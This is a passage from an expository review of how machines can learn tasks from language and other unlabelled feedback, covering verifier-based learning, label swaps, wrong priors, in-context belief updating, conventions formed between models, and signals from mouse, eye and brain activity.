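The method also adapted to individual preferences. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time. But a language model played both the user and the judge, so, as in the dialogue test by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated reactions came from the same kind of system that had to interpret them. The result shows that a model can learn what different people want, but it doesn't show that a model can cope with people who express approval in different ways.

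### What a verifier supplies

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which a machine can learn from verbal feedback without ever observing a reward. A hypothesis $\eta$ is a text that describes the task completely, and the learner can work out from it how good each action would be. The learner also has a verifier, which takes an action $a$, the feedback $o$ and a hypothesis, and returns a loss $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the feedback is consistent with the hypothesis. The remaining condition is that the true hypothesis has the lowest average loss.

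Suppose a coin always lands the same way up, and the learner has to find out which. It guesses heads and gets the feedback "match". The verifier then gives "always tails" a loss of 1, which leaves "always heads" as the answer.

Suppose the teacher uses two invented words, "dax" and "wug", instead of "match" and "miss". The learner calls heads and hears "dax", then calls tails and hears "wug". Either the coin always lands heads and "dax" means "match", or it always lands tails and "dax" means "miss". This is a label swap, and further calls cannot resolve it. Including the meaning of "dax" in each hypothesis would make the verifier easy to write, but two hypotheses that recommend opposite calls would still always have a loss of 0.

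The verifier thus contains the knowledge that an ungrounded learner lacks. Xu and colleagues classify interaction-grounded learning as a special case of their framework, which is formally correct. But a learner that doesn't know what the signals mean still needs some other way to choose between possible interpretations, such as assuming that random actions usually fail.

With a verifier, language can be far more informative than a reward. Suppose the learner must find a hidden sequence of four steps, with ten options for each. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas for how the difficulty grows, leaving out constant factors.

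| Feedback | Growth with $L$ steps and $S$ options | Four steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | $S^L$ | 10,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | $S \times L$ | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $L$ | 4 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

The HELiX algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback about as well as the best one. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action that looks most rewarding under the most optimistic hypothesis. In the practical version, a language model proposes several hypotheses that fit the feedback, so its understanding of language serves as the verifier. On the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this version collected more reward than the same model did when it proposed one hypothesis and acted on it immediately. These games test how well the learner explores, since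 the feedback is in plain language and hard to misread.

### When the prior is wrong

Confidently misreading a signal can do more harm than not knowing what it means. Suppose the teacher in the corridor of seven squares wants the cursor at square 7, and the only possible targets are the two ends. The teacher shakes their head for "correct" and nods for "incorrect". To a learner with no assumptions about nodding, the two ends remain equally likely, so it never chooses one.

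A second learner assumes that a nod means "correct" and that it reads each gesture correctly 80% of the time. Every move now favours square 1 by four to one. After two moves the lead is 16 to one, above the nine-to-one lead that the stopping rule of Grizou and colleagues requires. The learner moves the cursor to the wrong end and mistakes the teacher's nods of disapproval for approval.

The mistake does leave evidence. If the learner announces arrival in the middle of the corridor, which is wrong for either target, the teacher nods. That shows the first learner what a nod means, but the second may ignore it because it considers the nod equally unlikely for both targets. A safer design would treat the usual meaning as very likely instead of certain. If the learner initially gave the reversed meaning a probability of 1%, four such nods would make it the more likely meaning.

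Language models can revise their assumptions in roughly this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model how examples in a prompt change a model's behaviour by adding evidence to a prior:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the unusual interpretation and $c'$ the usual one. If $c$ starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and each example is four times as likely under $c$, the probability of $c$ is still below 1% after three examples, but reaches 29% after six and 87% after eight. In the experiments, which asked models to answer as various personas, evidence built up more slowly than the number of examples, but the shift was similarly sudden. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour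 of Llama-3.1-8B. A model can therefore appear unaffected by contrary evidence for some time before its behaviour changes.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested swapped labels directly. The prompt contained up to eight reviews, with the positive ones labelled "NEG" and the negative ones "POS". With normal labels, Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly. With eight swapped examples, 52.6% of its answers followed the swapped labels, so it neither kept the usual meanings nor adopted the new ones. (The paper's headline result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, counts answers that match both the normal and the swapped label, which is impossible when there are only two.)

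The eight models in the study had at most 12 billion parameters, and Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which much larger models did learn swapped labels. The test was also easier than a real interaction in one way, because the model could check each label against the review's text, while a learner that hasn't yet learned the task has less to check a reply against.

### Inventing a code with a partner

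Few studies test whether a language model can work out a private code from the conversation alone. The closest is *From Signals to Structure* (2026), in which one model describes objects to another in strings of arbitrary letters. The receiver has to learn the code from the history of the game. However, the receiver is instructed to prefer interpretations that fit past successful rounds, so it has information about success that a learner with unlabelled signals would lack.

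Other studies use ordinary words and test whether partners settle on shorthand, as two people might start calling a tangram "the dancer". According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of models both do this, but mixed pairs don't. The paper also cites a study using pictures of baskets in which pairs of models didn't settle on shorthand either. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared real pairs with artificial ones made by combining rounds from different pairs. They conclude that models agree on labels because they share a vocabulary for the task, not because they adapt to a particular partner.

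Training can change this. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a model trained in simulated games to be both understood and brief. Over a series of games with human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter and communication succeeded 16% more often. However, the model was the speaker and chose the shorthand itself, while the learner's problem is closer to interpreting someone else's shorthand.

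### Signals that words don't cover

Knowledge of language helps least with signals that people rarely write about. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 people reading chatbots' answers and tracked their eyes with webcams. Some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back and some barely read. The mouse followed the eyes closely on long answers, which people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. The same movement can therefore mean different things depending on the reader and the length of the text.

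Chang and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Recent language models given only the text did little better than guessing, and a model trained on text and preferences reached about 55%. Adding mouse and eye movements raised this to 64%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the 50 most useful measurements from all the data, including the test data. The decoder also needed people's stated preferences as labels, and the eye tracker needed calibration in every session.

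A language model helps even less with brain activity. Its training text may describe what an error-related potential usually looks like, but that description isn't enough to interpret one noisy recording from a particular person. In a speller, the model can predict the next letter without being able to interpret the EEG. A pretrained model can help with gestures that have a conventional meaning, such as a thumbs-up, but not with gestures that one person has made up. For made-up gestures and brain activity, the learner still has to work out the signals' meaning and the task together, or ask for a few labelled examples.
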